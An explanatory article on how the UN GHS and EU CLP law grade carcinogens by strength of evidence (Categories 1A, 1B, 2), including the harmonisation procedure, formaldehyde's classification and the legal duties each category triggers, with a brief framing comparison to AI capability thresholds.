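# How GHS and EU chemical law tie legal duties to the strength of evidence, and whether AI rules could do the same

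## What chemical hazard categories measure

The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) is a United Nations scheme for sorting chemicals by the harm they can do and informing the people who handle them. The European Union gives the scheme legal force through its Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP) Regulation. Other EU laws use the resulting categories to decide which substances need a warning and which ones companies may not sell for certain uses. For carcinogens and a few other kinds of hazard, the category records whether a substance is known, presumed or suspected to cause the harm. Legal duties therefore become stricter as the evidence gets stronger, which is unusual. AI developers and their regulators have a related difficulty because a model has either crossed a capability threshold or not, but tests often cannot settle whether it has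 a dangerous ability.

Work on the GHS goes back to the 1992 UN Conference on Environment and Development, where governments asked for a common system by 2000. Without one, according to the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), the tenth edition of the scheme, a chemical could count as a cause of cancer in one country and not in another, and exporters needed large staffs to keep up with the different labels. The drafters started from the rules of the United States, Canada and the EU and from the UN's transport rules. A UN committee approved the first version in December 2002 and has revised it every two years since.

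### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a substance's capacity to cause harm, regardless of whether anyone touches, swallows or breathes it in. Risk is the likelihood of harm, which also depends on exposure. The United Nations expresses this as hazard × exposure = risk. The formula shows that reducing either factor reduces the risk, and is not meant for calculation. Cyanide is very hazardous, for example, but it poses little risk in a sealed drum as long as the drum holds.

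Medicines show why the distinction matters for labels. A patient takes a prescribed dose, and a drug regulator has already judged the risk at that dose acceptable, so the leaflet in the box describes risks. A worker who makes the same drug may be exposed to it as dust, in amounts that nobody set in advance. That worker gets hazard information on a label and in a safety data sheet, a longer technical document that suppliers send with a chemical.

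The GHS classifies chemicals by hazard alone, without considering how likely they are to cause harm. Authorities may weigh that likelihood afterwards, when they decide what to do about a given product.

### Two scales that share their numbers

The GHS has a hazard class for each kind of harm and divides most classes into numbered hazard categories, with 1 as the highest. The number measures different things in different classes.

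Acute toxicity means serious harm, especially death, after a single or short exposure. The category depends on a dose, usually the LD50, the amount in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that kills half the test animals. The dose ranges for swallowed substances are as follows:

| Category | Oral LD50 (mg per kg of body weight) | Statement on an EU label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5 | Fatal if swallowed |
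| 2 | above 5, up to 50 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | above 50, up to 300 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | above 300, up to 2,000 | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | above 2,000, up to 5,000 | (the EU does not use this category) |

By a crude scaling from rats to a 70-kilogram adult, the upper limit of Category 1 is about a third of a gram, and that of Category 4 is 140 grams. Skin contact and inhalation have their own limits, based on the same principle. Eye damage is also graded by severity, but not by lethal dose. Category 1 covers damage that does not fully heal within a set period, normally 21 days, and Category 2 covers irritation that does.

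Carcinogenicity categories depend on the strength of the evidence, not on dose bands. Category 1A is for substances known to cause cancer in people, based mostly on human evidence. Category 1B is for substances that experts presume cause cancer in people, based mostly on animal evidence. Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens, for which the evidence is weaker. The hazard classes for mutagenicity (damage to the genes of reproductive cells) and reproductive toxicity use the same three categories.

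"Category 2" means unrelated things for acute toxicity and for cancer. If a liquid is in Category 2 for acute toxicity, a few grams could kill an adult, and the label reads "Fatal if swallowed", in the wording that REACH Online reproduces from CLP. A carcinogen is in Category 2 when the evidence that it causes cancer is limited. Its label has the signal word "Warning" and reads "Suspected of causing cancer", whereas the label for a Category 1 carcinogen has "Danger" and "May cause cancer". A substance in Category 2 for cancer may be a strong carcinogen, a weak one or, if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, not a carcinogen at all.

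A carcinogen's hazard category does not show its potency (how much cancer a given dose causes), which varies greatly between carcinogens. The drafters knew that they had left potency out, and the United Nations still lists methods for estimating it as work to be done. A solvent that causes one extra tumour per thousand heavily exposed workers belongs in Category 1A if several large studies have firmly established the effect. A second solvent might be fifty times as potent, but if the only evidence is one rat experiment with an unremarkable result, it will normally be placed in Category 2. In practice, category and potency are probably not quite independent, since a study of a given size is more likely to detect a potent carcinogen than a weak one.

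A new study can also change a substance's evidence category, even though the substance itself has not changed. The GHS uses existing data and does not require anyone to run new tests, so a carcinogen's category partly reflects how thoroughly people have studied it. Under the GHS guidance for classifiers, a substance is "not classified" if its carcinogenicity data fall short of the criteria, and "classification not possible" applies if it has no such data. Neither outcome puts a cancer warning on the label, so a buyer who sees no warning cannot tell whether the substance had reassuring results or was never tested.

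### What the GHS leaves to governments

The GHS harmonises classification criteria, labels and safety data sheets. It leaves what the United Nations calls "risk management decisions", such as limits on how much of a chemical workers may breathe, to national authorities, on the grounds that these decisions usually also require an assessment of exposure. The GHS therefore does not oblige a government to ban or restrict a known carcinogen.

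The GHS is a voluntary agreement, as the British regulator HSE notes in *The GB CLP Regulation*, and each country has to pass its own law to make it binding. An authority can choose which hazard classes to adopt and, within a class, which categories. The drafters call these classes and categories building blocks. The authority may not alter the cut-off values of a category it adopts, and it must include every category above the lowest one it adopts, so it cannot regulate suspected carcinogens while ignoring known ones. It may merge 1A and 1B into a single Category 1.

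Governments have used this freedom. Argentina adopted the fifth edition for workplaces only, according to model legislation for the Caribbean from UNITAR, the UN's training institute. Transport rules have so far left out long-term effects such as cancer, because a lorry driver is more likely to be exposed by a spill than by years of contact. The EU dropped the mildest of the GHS's five categories of acute toxicity. The CLP text in REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic* lists the other four.

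In United States workplace law, classifying a chemical as a carcinogen mainly triggers duties to inform. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses the same categories, 1A, 1B and 2. The SCHC-OSHA Alliance's *Carcinogenicity* (2025), a guide by OSHA's partners in a professional society for hazard communication, lists the same label precautions for all three, including protective gloves and locked storage. The signal word, the hazard statement and one rule about mixtures depend on the strength of the evidence. A mixture with at least 0.1% of a Category 1 carcinogen needs the cancer warning on its label. For a Category 2 carcinogen, the label warning is optional between 0.1% and 1%, but the safety data sheet must still give the information.

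Even if the evidence as a whole does not meet the criteria for the lowest category, the supplier must note on the safety data sheet any sound study that finds a statistically significant sign of cancer. The SCHC-OSHA Alliance also warns that classification does not indicate the level of cancer risk in use. OSHA regulates some carcinogens more heavily, one by one, in a separate part of its rules. Once OSHA has determined in those rules that a chemical is a carcinogen, suppliers must classify it as one, so in these cases the classification follows from the regulation.

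### How CLP brings the scheme into EU law

The European Parliament and the Council adopted CLP as *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2008). It makes the GHS criteria binding on companies that sell chemicals in the EU. CLP requires labels and suitable packaging. Stricter measures, up to bans, come from other EU laws that refer to its categories.

The GHS is revised every two years, and CLP lags behind it. The UN's economic commission for Europe published the current edition, the eleventh, on 12 September 2025, according to Trace One's *The eleventh revision of GHS has been published*. Draft amendments for a twelfth were out for review after a July 2026 session, according to CIRS Group, a compliance consultancy. On 17 August 2026 the European Commission gave notice that it plans to bring revisions 8 to 11 into CLP together. National Law Review reports that adoption is proposed for the fourth quarter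 of 2026 and that comments are open until 16 October. Its list of changes includes chemicals under pressure, skin sensitisation and non-animal tests, but does not mention carcinogenicity. American workplace law follows the seventh edition and parts of the eighth, so American and EU companies are working from different versions of the GHS.

A substance gets its category under CLP by one of two routes.

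Manufacturers, importers and industrial users normally classify a substance themselves, and must do so before they put it on the market (REACH Online, *Article 4*). They apply the criteria to the data they can find and don't need an authority's approval first. This is quick, but it leaves the judgement to companies with a commercial interest in a mild classification. Two suppliers can also classify the same substance differently. To address this, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024) amended CLP to require a company that departs from the most severe classification in the public inventory to give its reason.

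The other route is harmonised classification, in which the EU sets the category and every supplier must use it. A harmonised classification replaces the supplier's own judgement only for the hazard classes it covers. If the EU has classified a substance as a Category 1B carcinogen but has not classified its effect on the eyes, the supplier must still assess the eye hazard itself.

Article 36 of CLP normally requires harmonised classification for the hazards that regulators worry about most. It lists carcinogenicity, mutagenicity and reproductive toxicity in all their categories, along with respiratory sensitisation (allergy of the airways). The 2024 amendment added endocrine disruption (interference with hormones) and several classes for substances that persist in the environment. Active substances in pesticides and biocides go through harmonised classification whatever their hazard. For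 other substances and hazards, whoever proposes an EU-wide classification has to show why it is needed.

### The harmonised procedure and how long it takes

A national authority can propose a harmonised classification, and the Commission can ask the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) or the European Food Safety Authority to prepare a proposal. A company can propose one only if no entry yet exists for that hazard class. If it has new evidence against an existing entry, it must take its case to a national authority, which may refuse it.

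National authorities and companies must first notify ECHA that they intend to propose a classification, and ECHA publishes the notice within a week. *Harmonisation of Classification and Labelling* (2023), ECHA's internal procedure, describes the later steps. Staff check whether the dossier meets the legal requirements and send it back until it does. ECHA then opens a public consultation, publishes the comments that are not confidential and asks the submitter to answer them. A rapporteur from the Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC), the agency's scientific committee, drafts an opinion. The other members comment in writing, a working group reviews the evidence for each hazard class, and the full committee adopts the final text. RAC can choose a different category from the one proposed, or none. Despite its name, the committee assesses hazard rather than risk at this stage.

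The opinion goes to the European Commission, which decides whether harmonisation is appropriate. If so, the Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, that adds the substance to an annex of CLP.

RAC has 18 months to give its opinion, counted from the day the dossier passes the check. In slides on pesticides, ECHA (2025) lists the mismatch with the EU pesticide approval timetable among the main challenges, because an approval decision can come 10 to 16 months after the consultation on the draft assessment. The two periods start at different events, but the approval decision could still arrive before the hazard opinion.

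Under the European Union's 2024 amendment, the Commission should act on an opinion "without undue delay, and preferably before the end of the calendar year following" its publication. That allows between one year and almost two, depending on the month in which the opinion appears. In September 2025 the Commission's proposal for 38 new and 10 changed entries, based on RAC opinions from 2024, was still a draft, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Changes to harmonized classification and labelling of certain substances (CLP Regulation)* (2025). Once an act enters into force, suppliers usually have 18 months to change their labels. In a typical case, the Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1222* (2025) on 2 April 2025, and the Official Journal published it on 20 June. Compliance becomes mandatory on 1 February 2027, according to CIRS Group's *EU Revises Annex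 VI of CLP Regulation*.

The route takes roughly four to five years from an accepted dossier to a binding label if RAC and the Commission use all the time they have. It can go faster, and the Commission has a procedure for urgent cases. It can also take longer, since "preferably" does not set a strict deadline and the estimate excludes preparing the dossier. Meanwhile, suppliers must still classify the substance themselves, so a substance awaiting a harmonised entry may already carry a cancer warning from one company and none from another.

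## How evidence places a carcinogen in Category 1A, 1B or 2

Section 3.6.2 of CLP's Annex I, reproduced in REACHonline's *Classification criteria for substances*, sets out two steps for classifying carcinogens. The classifier first grades how strongly the human studies and the animal studies each show that the substance causes cancer. These grades, called the strength of evidence, indicate a category. The classifier then considers everything else known about the substance, such as how it produces tumours and whether the same could happen in people, and may move it to a higher or lower category. CLP calls the combined judgement weight of evidence.

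Both steps rely on expert judgment rather than a score. The classifier has to consider all existing data from "reliable and acceptable studies", and experts decide which studies qualify. Their judgments can be wrong. A dispute over how RAC had weighed one study led the EU courts to annul titanium dioxide's classification as a suspected carcinogen.

### "Sufficient" and "limited" evidence

CLP takes both terms from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which has long run its own evaluations of carcinogens.

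Human evidence is sufficient if studies have found a positive relationship between exposure and cancer and can rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". It is limited if there is a positive association and a causal explanation is credible, but chance, bias or confounding could still explain it. Chance is the main worry when a study has only a handful of cases. Bias is an error in how researchers choose people or measure exposure, such as when cancer patients try harder than healthy people to remember past exposures. Confounding occurs when people who are exposed also tend to have another cause of cancer, such as when workers who handle a solvent also smoke more.

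Like the categories, these grades do not measure the size of the effect. A sevenfold excess of cancer based on six deaths may still be limited evidence.

Animal evidence is normally sufficient when the substance caused more malignant tumours, or a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones, in at least two species or in at least two independent studies of one species. A single well-conducted study can be enough if tumours increase in both sexes. Even a study in one sex of one species might be enough if the tumours are exceptional in number, site, type or age at onset. Evidence is limited when the data suggest an effect but are not conclusive, for example because there was only one experiment, the tumours were all benign, there are open questions about the study's design, or the substance only promoted tumours in a narrow range of tissues.

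IARC (2019) has since revised its definitions, but CLP still quotes the older wording. Most of the differences are small, such as a few more examples of limited animal evidence, including studies of pets. The larger change concerns mechanistic evidence, which is about how a substance might cause cancer in the body. IARC's advisers wanted more emphasis on such evidence, according to its *2019 Preamble summary statement* (2019). IARC now grades it separately, alongside the human and animal studies, and looks for ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, such as damaging genes or suppressing the immune system. Under CLP, mechanistic evidence is mostly considered at the second step.

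### From grades to categories

The table shows how CLP classifies each combination of grades before the second step, and how IARC would normally classify the same evidence if the mechanistic findings were weak.

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Starting point under CLP | IARC group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | 1A (known) | 1 (carcinogenic) |
| Limited | Sufficient | 1B (presumed) | 2A (probably carcinogenic) |
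| Less than limited | Sufficient | 1B (presumed) | 2B (possibly carcinogenic) |
| Limited | Limited | 2 (suspected), or 1B case by case | 2B (possibly carcinogenic) |
| Limited | Less than limited | 2 (suspected) | 2B (possibly carcinogenic) |
| Less than limited | Limited | 2 (suspected) | 3 (not classifiable) |
| Less than limited | Less than limited | Not classified | 3 (not classifiable) |

IARC's Group 2B does not correspond to the EU's Category 2, though the similar labels are easy to confuse. IARC put quinoline in Group 2B on inadequate human and sufficient animal evidence, and styrene in Group 2A on limited human and sufficient animal evidence. Under CLP, the evidence grades for both substances point to Category 1B. The CLP criteria give more weight to animal studies than IARC's do. Sufficient animal evidence alone makes a substance a presumed human carcinogen under CLP, and limited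 animal evidence is enough for a warning label. IARC would call a substance with only limited animal evidence "not classifiable".

The row with limited evidence in both humans and animals is the only one in which two weak findings can together justify a stronger category. CLP leaves this to "scientific judgement" in each case and doesn't list the circumstances that would justify it. A fair argument for combining the findings is that the two kinds of study are usually doubted for different reasons. Unrecorded smoking, for example, might explain cancer in a study of workers but not tumours in rats. It is therefore less likely that both findings are mistaken than that either one is, especially if the tumours are in the same organ.

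### What raises or lowers concern

For the second step, CLP lists eleven factors, though a full list would be very long. Several relate to the tumours themselves. Concern rises if tumours appear at several sites, in both sexes or in several species, if they appear early, or if benign growths turn malignant. Concern falls if untreated animals of that strain often develop the same tumour. However, IARC cautions against using this to dismiss a significant difference from the control animals in the same experiment.

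Other factors help determine whether animal results apply to people. A chemical structure close to that of a proven carcinogen raises concern. Concern may be lower if tumours appeared only at doses so toxic that they damaged the tissue, or if rats absorb and break down the substance differently from humans. The mode of action, the chain of events that leads from exposure to tumour, can matter most. Rodents get some thyroid, kidney and bladder tumours through mechanisms that do not operate in humans.

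Lowering concern generally requires more complete information than raising it. In practice, this rule matters most for substances that cause tumours in well-performed animal studies. According to *Carcinogens, germ cell mutagens, reproductive toxicants*, a summary of the CLP criteria by the French national research organisation CNRS, such a substance goes into Category 1B or 2 by default, and only strong evidence that its tumours arise in a way that does not apply to people can prevent this. It therefore keeps its classification if nobody knows whether the mechanism is relevant.

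The criteria show the same preference elsewhere. For instance, a label may limit its cancer warning to inhalation only if there is conclusive proof that no other route of exposure is dangerous. A substance that nobody has tested for carcinogenicity can go into any of the three categories if a chemically similar substance causes tumours and other evidence substantially supports the classification. CLP's example is dyes related to benzidine.

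In practice, whoever wants the milder category, usually the manufacturer, has to provide the evidence for it. Some substances that are harmless to people will therefore carry a cancer warning until somebody pays for the studies that would remove it, and perhaps nobody will if the product has small sales. If the burden were reversed, some real carcinogens would go without a warning for just as long.

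### Three invented substances

The substances and data in this subsection are invented.

Researchers in three countries followed 40,000 workers who handled solvent A. They counted 120 deaths from bladder cancer, twice the 60 expected from rates in the general population. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 1.7 to 2.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The death rate rose with exposure in all three countries, and the excess remained after the researchers adjusted for smoking and other known causes of bladder cancer. This is sufficient human evidence, so solvent A goes into Category 1A. Rats and mice that inhaled the solvent did not get tumours, but this does not change the category, because animal tests are used to predict effects in people and the effect in people is already known.

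There are no human studies of dye B. In one laboratory, 11 of 50 male rats on the highest dose developed malignant kidney tumours, compared with none of 50 controls. In a second laboratory, the figures were 13 of 50 and 1 of 50. Female rats and mice had no extra tumours. Two independent studies in one species count as sufficient animal evidence, so the classification starts at Category 1B.

The manufacturer then argues that dye B damages the kidney by binding to a protein that only male rats produce. At first its only evidence is one experiment showing that the dye binds to the protein. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't rule out others, so dye B stays in 1B. Five years later the manufacturer can show that male rats bred without the protein don't get the tumours, that human kidneys have nothing similar, and that the dye doesn't damage DNA. Classifiers can now disregard the kidney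 tumours, and since there is no other evidence of cancer, dye B loses its classification. If the evidence were stronger than the single experiment but weaker than the later findings, they might choose Category 2.

For resin C, researchers compared 200 lung cancer patients with 400 people without cancer. Thirty-six of the patients and 44 of the others had worked with the resin. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of exposure in the two groups, is (36/164) ÷ (44/356), or about 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 2.9. But the researchers did not record smoking, so the human evidence is limited. One rat experiment found more lung tumours, but they were all benign and all in males, so the animal evidence is limited too.

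Resin C fits best in Category 2. A classifier could argue for 1B because rats and people had tumours in the same organ, and the argument would be stronger if the resin also caused mutations in living animals. Two competent panels could easily disagree. A new human study with good smoking data might settle the classification. If the study found no association, the rat experiment alone would keep resin C in Category 2. If the study was large enough and still found the association, the resin could move to 1A without further animal work.

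### Formaldehyde: one definition, two readings

In 2011, EU law classified formaldehyde, a gas used to make resins, disinfectants and preservatives, in Category 2. France proposed moving it to 1A because of evidence linking it to nasopharyngeal cancer, a rare tumour of the upper throat, behind the nose. ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Formaldehyde* (2012) records that RAC disagreed and chose 1B. IARC classifies formaldehyde in Group 1.

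RAC judged the animal evidence sufficient. In several studies, rats breathed formaldehyde for about two years. None had malignant nasal tumours at 2 parts per million (ppm) or below, but about 1% had the main type of nasal cancer at 6 ppm, between 4% and 22% at 10 ppm, and around 40% at 15 ppm. Fewer than one in a thousand untreated rats gets this cancer.

The human evidence came mainly from a US National Cancer Institute study of about 25,600 workers at ten plants. By the end of 1994, eight workers exposed to formaldehyde had died of nasopharyngeal cancer, compared with roughly four expected from national rates, a ratio of 2.1. This excess is statistically significant by the 95% confidence interval in France's proposal (1.05 to 4.21), which excludes a ratio of 1, but not by the exact interval in RAC's account of the study (0.91 to 4.14). Both intervals are based on the same deaths and seem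 to differ only because of the method of calculation, which shows how little data there was. The trend was more convincing, because the risk of death rose with a worker's highest peak exposure.

A re-analysis by Marsh and Youk made the result harder to interpret. Two workers without exposure had also died of nasopharyngeal cancer. Six of the ten total deaths were among workers at one plant, in Wallingford, who died of the cancer at more than seven times the local rate. The rate across the other nine plants combined was almost exactly normal. High peaks of exposure didn't obviously explain the difference, since one of the other plants had nearly as many workers with such peaks but only one death. Of seven Wallingford workers with the cancer, three had been exposed for three months or less, one of them for only a few days.

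Marsh and colleagues suspected metalwork instead, because five of the seven had also worked in silversmithing or other metal trades. The odds ratio for silversmithing was 14, but its confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 758, and RAC didn't find the explanation substantiated. RAC also gave little weight to two other large studies, one British and one American, that had found no excess of nasopharyngeal cancer. The cancer is so rare that the American study, with 11,000 workers, had only a 13% chance of detecting a doubled death rate. Some smaller studies that started from cancer patients did find a link.

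RAC concluded that a causal interpretation was plausible, but that it could not rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence. This conclusion matches the definition of limited evidence almost word for word. Limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence lead to Category 1B.

The second step didn't change the result, because the case for lowering concern was incomplete. Some commenters on the proposal argued against Category 1 because of formaldehyde's mode of action. They thought tumours arise only above a threshold concentration, at which formaldehyde kills cells in the nose and the tissue has to keep regrowing. RAC agreed that regrowth was important. However, there were also hints of faster cell growth and DNA damage below 2 ppm in the studies, and there was too little data to establish or exclude a threshold. Monkeys that breathed formaldehyde had damage similar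 to the rats', which suggested that the mechanism was relevant to humans.

According to RAC's summary, IARC reviewed the same American study and thought bias or confounding was unlikely to explain the link with nasopharyngeal cancer. IARC also concluded that formaldehyde causes leukaemia. RAC doubted this, partly because inhaling formaldehyde does not raise its level in the blood, which makes it hard to see how it would cause cancer so far from the nose. The US National Toxicology Program (NTP) agrees with IARC and lists formaldehyde as a known human carcinogen, a status that requires sufficient evidence from human studies. Three independent review groups supported the listing.

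RAC and IARC used practically the same definition of sufficient evidence. On nasopharyngeal cancer, they disagreed about whether a cluster of deaths at one plant still allows "reasonable confidence", and the definition has no number that could settle this. A more precise definition probably wouldn't have helped much, because the difficulty lay in the data. The graded categories limited the consequences of this disagreement. If the law had depended only on whether formaldehyde was proven to cause cancer in people, the two committees would have given opposite answers. With grades, the EU label reads "May cause cancer" for both 1A and 1B.

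Formaldehyde is still in Category 1B. RAC reviewed the entry again in ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Formaldehyde …%* (2022), but only for hazards other than cancer, such as acute toxicity.

### Mixtures

A mixture such as a glue, paint or cleaner takes on the category of a carcinogenic ingredient when that ingredient reaches a threshold concentration. REACHonline's *Classification criteria for mixtures* gives the threshold as 0.1% for Category 1A or 1B and 1% for Category 2, by weight for solids and liquids and by volume for gases. If a mixture contains at least 0.1% of a Category 2 carcinogen, the supplier must provide a safety data sheet on request, even if the mixture itself is not classified.

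Suppose an adhesive contains 0.2% formaldehyde by weight. While formaldehyde was in Category 2, the limit was 1%, so the adhesive needed no cancer warning. In Category 1B the limit is 0.1%, so the same adhesive is a Category 1B carcinogen and its label must say "May cause cancer". The recipe and users' exposure have not changed. The maker can cut the formaldehyde to below 0.1%, find a substitute or accept the label.

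The limits apply to each ingredient separately. An adhesive with 0.6% each of two Category 2 carcinogens stays below the 1% limit, although together they make up 1.2%. Like the categories, the general limits do not account for potency. A company can rarely avoid classification by testing the finished product, because test results for a whole mixture count only if they show effects that the data on its ingredients did not.

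### Mutagens and reproductive toxicants

The criteria for mutagens, which CNRS sets out in full, depend more on the type of test than on grades such as sufficient and limited. Category 1A requires positive human epidemiological studies. The usual evidence for Category 1B is a test in live mammals that shows heritable mutations. Mutations in the animals' ordinary body cells can also suffice if there is some evidence that the substance can affect germ cells, which become eggs and sperm. Category 2 needs only positive tests in ordinary body cells, mostly in live mammals.

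The wording of a hazard label can differ widely from the evidence behind it, as it does for formaldehyde. RAC put formaldehyde in Category 2 for mutagenicity, with the statement "Suspected of causing genetic defects", because it damages DNA where it touches the body. Yet ECHA's 2012 opinion records that inhaled formaldehyde doesn't reach the germ cells and that there was no scientific indication that it causes heritable mutations. RAC was following official guidance, under which damage in ordinary body cells is enough for Category 2.

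Reproductive toxicity covers harm to sexual function and fertility and harm to the developing child. It has the same three categories, plus a separate one for effects on or through breastfeeding. A dose that makes a pregnant animal ill can harm her offspring indirectly, so classifiers also have to judge whether the substance would have harmed the offspring even if the mother had stayed well. The EU's newer classes for endocrine disruptors also separate known or presumed hazards from suspected ones.

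### What "not classified" means

CLP has no category for substances that studies have cleared, so they look the same as untested ones. IARC warns that its Group 3 is "not a determination of non-carcinogenicity" and often reflects gaps in research, but it can add a sentence describing a substance as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. The animal evidence for that description must include well-conducted negative studies in both sexes of at least two species.

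In its opinions, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) distinguishes between failure to meet the criteria and inconclusive data. In 2022, it left formaldehyde solutions unclassified as flammable liquids because those with up to 7% methanol did not meet the criteria. It also left them unclassified as corrosive to metals, but "due to inconclusive data". The reported corrosion rates were far below the limit, but it was unclear exactly how the tests had been done, and the aluminium test had been run at 35°C instead of 55°C.

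REACH, the EU's main law on the registration and restriction of chemicals, fills some of the gaps. Companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data, with more data required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Simple mutagenicity tests are required from the lowest tier. A long-term cancer study may be required only from 1,000 tonnes a year, and then normally only if people are widely or repeatedly exposed and earlier tests have shown a warning sign, such as mutations or abnormal tissue growth. This saves money and animals and directs testing towards the substances most likely to pose a risk. But most registered substances never have a full cancer study, so for many of them "not classified" still means that they have not been thoroughly tested.

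## What each category triggers in EU law

EU laws on particular products and places, such as pesticides, toys and factories, attach stricter duties to CLP's categories without a second review of the evidence. If a chemical is put in a stricter category because of a new rat study, shops may therefore have to stop selling paint strippers that contain it, even if nobody has ever assessed the risk from paint strippers.

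### Four kinds of legal link

The legal effects of a category differ in how much discretion they leave. An information duty requires the supplier to tell people about the hazard, and those people decide how to respond. If a category opens a further procedure, the substance becomes eligible for control, but an authority still has to decide whether to act. A ban with derogations applies unless a use meets the conditions for an exemption. Under a ban without derogations, nobody can grant an exception.

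The table shows the main legal consequences of each carcinogen category. The percentages are general limits, which apply unless EU law sets a specific limit for the substance.

| Law | 1A (known) | 1B (presumed) | 2 (suspected) | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP label | "Danger"; H350, "May cause cancer" | Same as 1A | "Warning"; H351, "Suspected of causing cancer" | Information duty |
| REACH Article 57: substances of very high concern | Eligible | Same as 1A | Not eligible as a carcinogen | Further procedure |
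| REACH Article 68(2): fast-track limits on consumer uses | Available | Same as 1A | Not available | Further procedure |
| REACH Annex XVII, entry 28: sale to the public | Banned at 0.1% or more | Same as 1A | Allowed | Ban with fixed exemptions |
| Worker directive | Replace if technically possible, otherwise contain and minimise | Same as 1A | General rules on chemicals at work | Closest to a ban with derogations |
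| Pesticides | No approval unless exposure is negligible | Same as 1A, but a temporary exemption is possible if there is a safe threshold | Approval possible | Ban with derogations |
| Biocides | No approval without a derogation | Same as 1A | Approval possible | Ban with derogations |
| Toys | Banned above 0.1% in parts a child can reach | Same as 1A | Banned above 1% in parts a child can reach | Ban with derogations |
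| Cosmetics | Banned without an exemption | Same as 1A | Banned, but exemptions are easier | Ban with derogations |

REACHonline's *Label elements for carcinogenicity* lists the same precautionary advice for all three categories, as American labels do. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* reports that ministers have since approved a package postponing CLP's revised rules from 2028 to 2030. The two cancer statements stay the same.

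The legal duties also depend on who assigned the category. The ban on sales to the public applies only to substances with a harmonised classification, and only after the Commission has added them to an appendix of REACH. The worker directive applies to any substance that meets the criteria for Category 1A or 1B, so a supplier's own classification is enough to alert an employer. A substance awaiting a harmonised entry may therefore be subject to strict rules in a factory while shops can still sell it.

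### REACH: two procedures and a ban

Under Article 57 of REACH, carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants in Category 1A or 1B qualify as substances of very high concern, but they do not go on the official list automatically. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, must first propose them. If a substance already has a harmonised classification, the proposer can rely on that entry without arguing the science again.

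Listing first brings information duties. Anyone who supplies an article, such as a chair or a cable, with more than 0.1% of the substance by weight must tell business customers that it contains the substance. Consumers who ask must get an answer within 45 days. The Commission may later move the substance to a second list, and companies then need an authorisation to use it after a set date. If a carcinogen has no known safe level, the applicant must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that there is no suitable alternative. Trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent in Category 1B, has needed an authorisation since April 2016.

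A Category 2 classification alone does not qualify a carcinogen for this route. Authorities can still propose the substance if they have evidence of probable serious effects that cause an equivalent level of concern, but they must make that case for each substance separately.

Article 68(2) of REACH lets the Commission restrict consumer uses of substances in Category 1A or 1B without the dossier and committee review that an ordinary restriction requires. The ordinary process can take about 27 months before member states vote: 12 to prepare the dossier, 12 for ECHA's committees on risk and on costs and benefits, and three for the Commission to draft the text. In 2018 the Commission used Article 68(2) to limit 33 substances, including formaldehyde, in clothing, shoes and other textiles that touch the skin.

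Entries 28 to 30 of Annex XVII go further and ban the sale to the public of carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants in Category 1A or 1B, whether pure or in a mixture above the concentration limit. Professionals can still buy these products in packaging marked "Restricted to professional users". The entries exempt a few kinds of goods, such as motor fuels, artists' paints and medicines, mostly because other laws cover them or because a ban would be impractical. They include no procedure for the maker of another product, such as a household glue or cleaner, to request an exemption, however low the product's risk.

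The EU can also ban a Category 2 substance, but it needs grounds beyond the classification itself. Dichloromethane, a suspected carcinogen, was common in paint strippers. The EU took these products off the consumer market through a separate restriction, mainly because the vapour had killed people who used them in badly ventilated rooms.

### The worker directive

The European Union's *Directive 2004/37/EC* (2004) protects people who work with carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants. Employers must reduce the use of such a substance, in particular by replacing it with something less dangerous "in so far as is technically possible", in EU Monitor's text of the directive. If they cannot replace it, they must use a closed system. If that is not possible, they must keep exposure as low as is technically possible. On this wording, an employer must use a technically possible substitute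 even if it costs more.

Of the four kinds of link, these duties come closest to a ban with a derogation, but employers judge for themselves whether they qualify, and an inspector may or may not check. For carcinogens and mutagens, employers must also keep lists of exposed workers for at least 40 years after exposure ends, because the cancers can take decades to appear.

The carcinogens directive does not cover suspected carcinogens (Category 2), which come under a more general directive on chemicals at work. That directive also makes substitution the preferred measure but lets the employer take exposure into account. If an assessment shows only a slight risk because the quantities are small, ordinary precautions are enough. The carcinogens directive has no equivalent exemption for small amounts of a Category 1B carcinogen.

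Some substances also have a binding limit on their concentration in workplace air. Employers who meet the limit must still comply with the other duties, including replacement, as a recital on EU Monitor explains. One reason is that scientists cannot identify a harmless level of exposure for mutagens and most carcinogens, according to the Council of the EU's *Revision of Directive 2004/37/EC on carcinogens, mutagens and reprotoxic substances at work* (2025). A limit therefore reduces the risk without eliminating it, and its level partly reflects what industry can achieve.

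Classification brings a substance under the directive immediately, but setting a limit value requires an amending directive, usually after a scientific opinion from RAC, consultation with employers and unions, and a study of the costs. The EU has just completed the sixth such revision. The European Parliament approved it on 6 October 2026 by 499 votes to 49, with 104 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *Dangerous chemicals face stricter limits in EU workplace safety overhaul*. The Council of the EU's *Council greenlights measures to protect workers from exposure to hazardous substances* (2026) announced the final adoption on 19 October. Member states have two years from the amending directive's entry into force to change their own laws.

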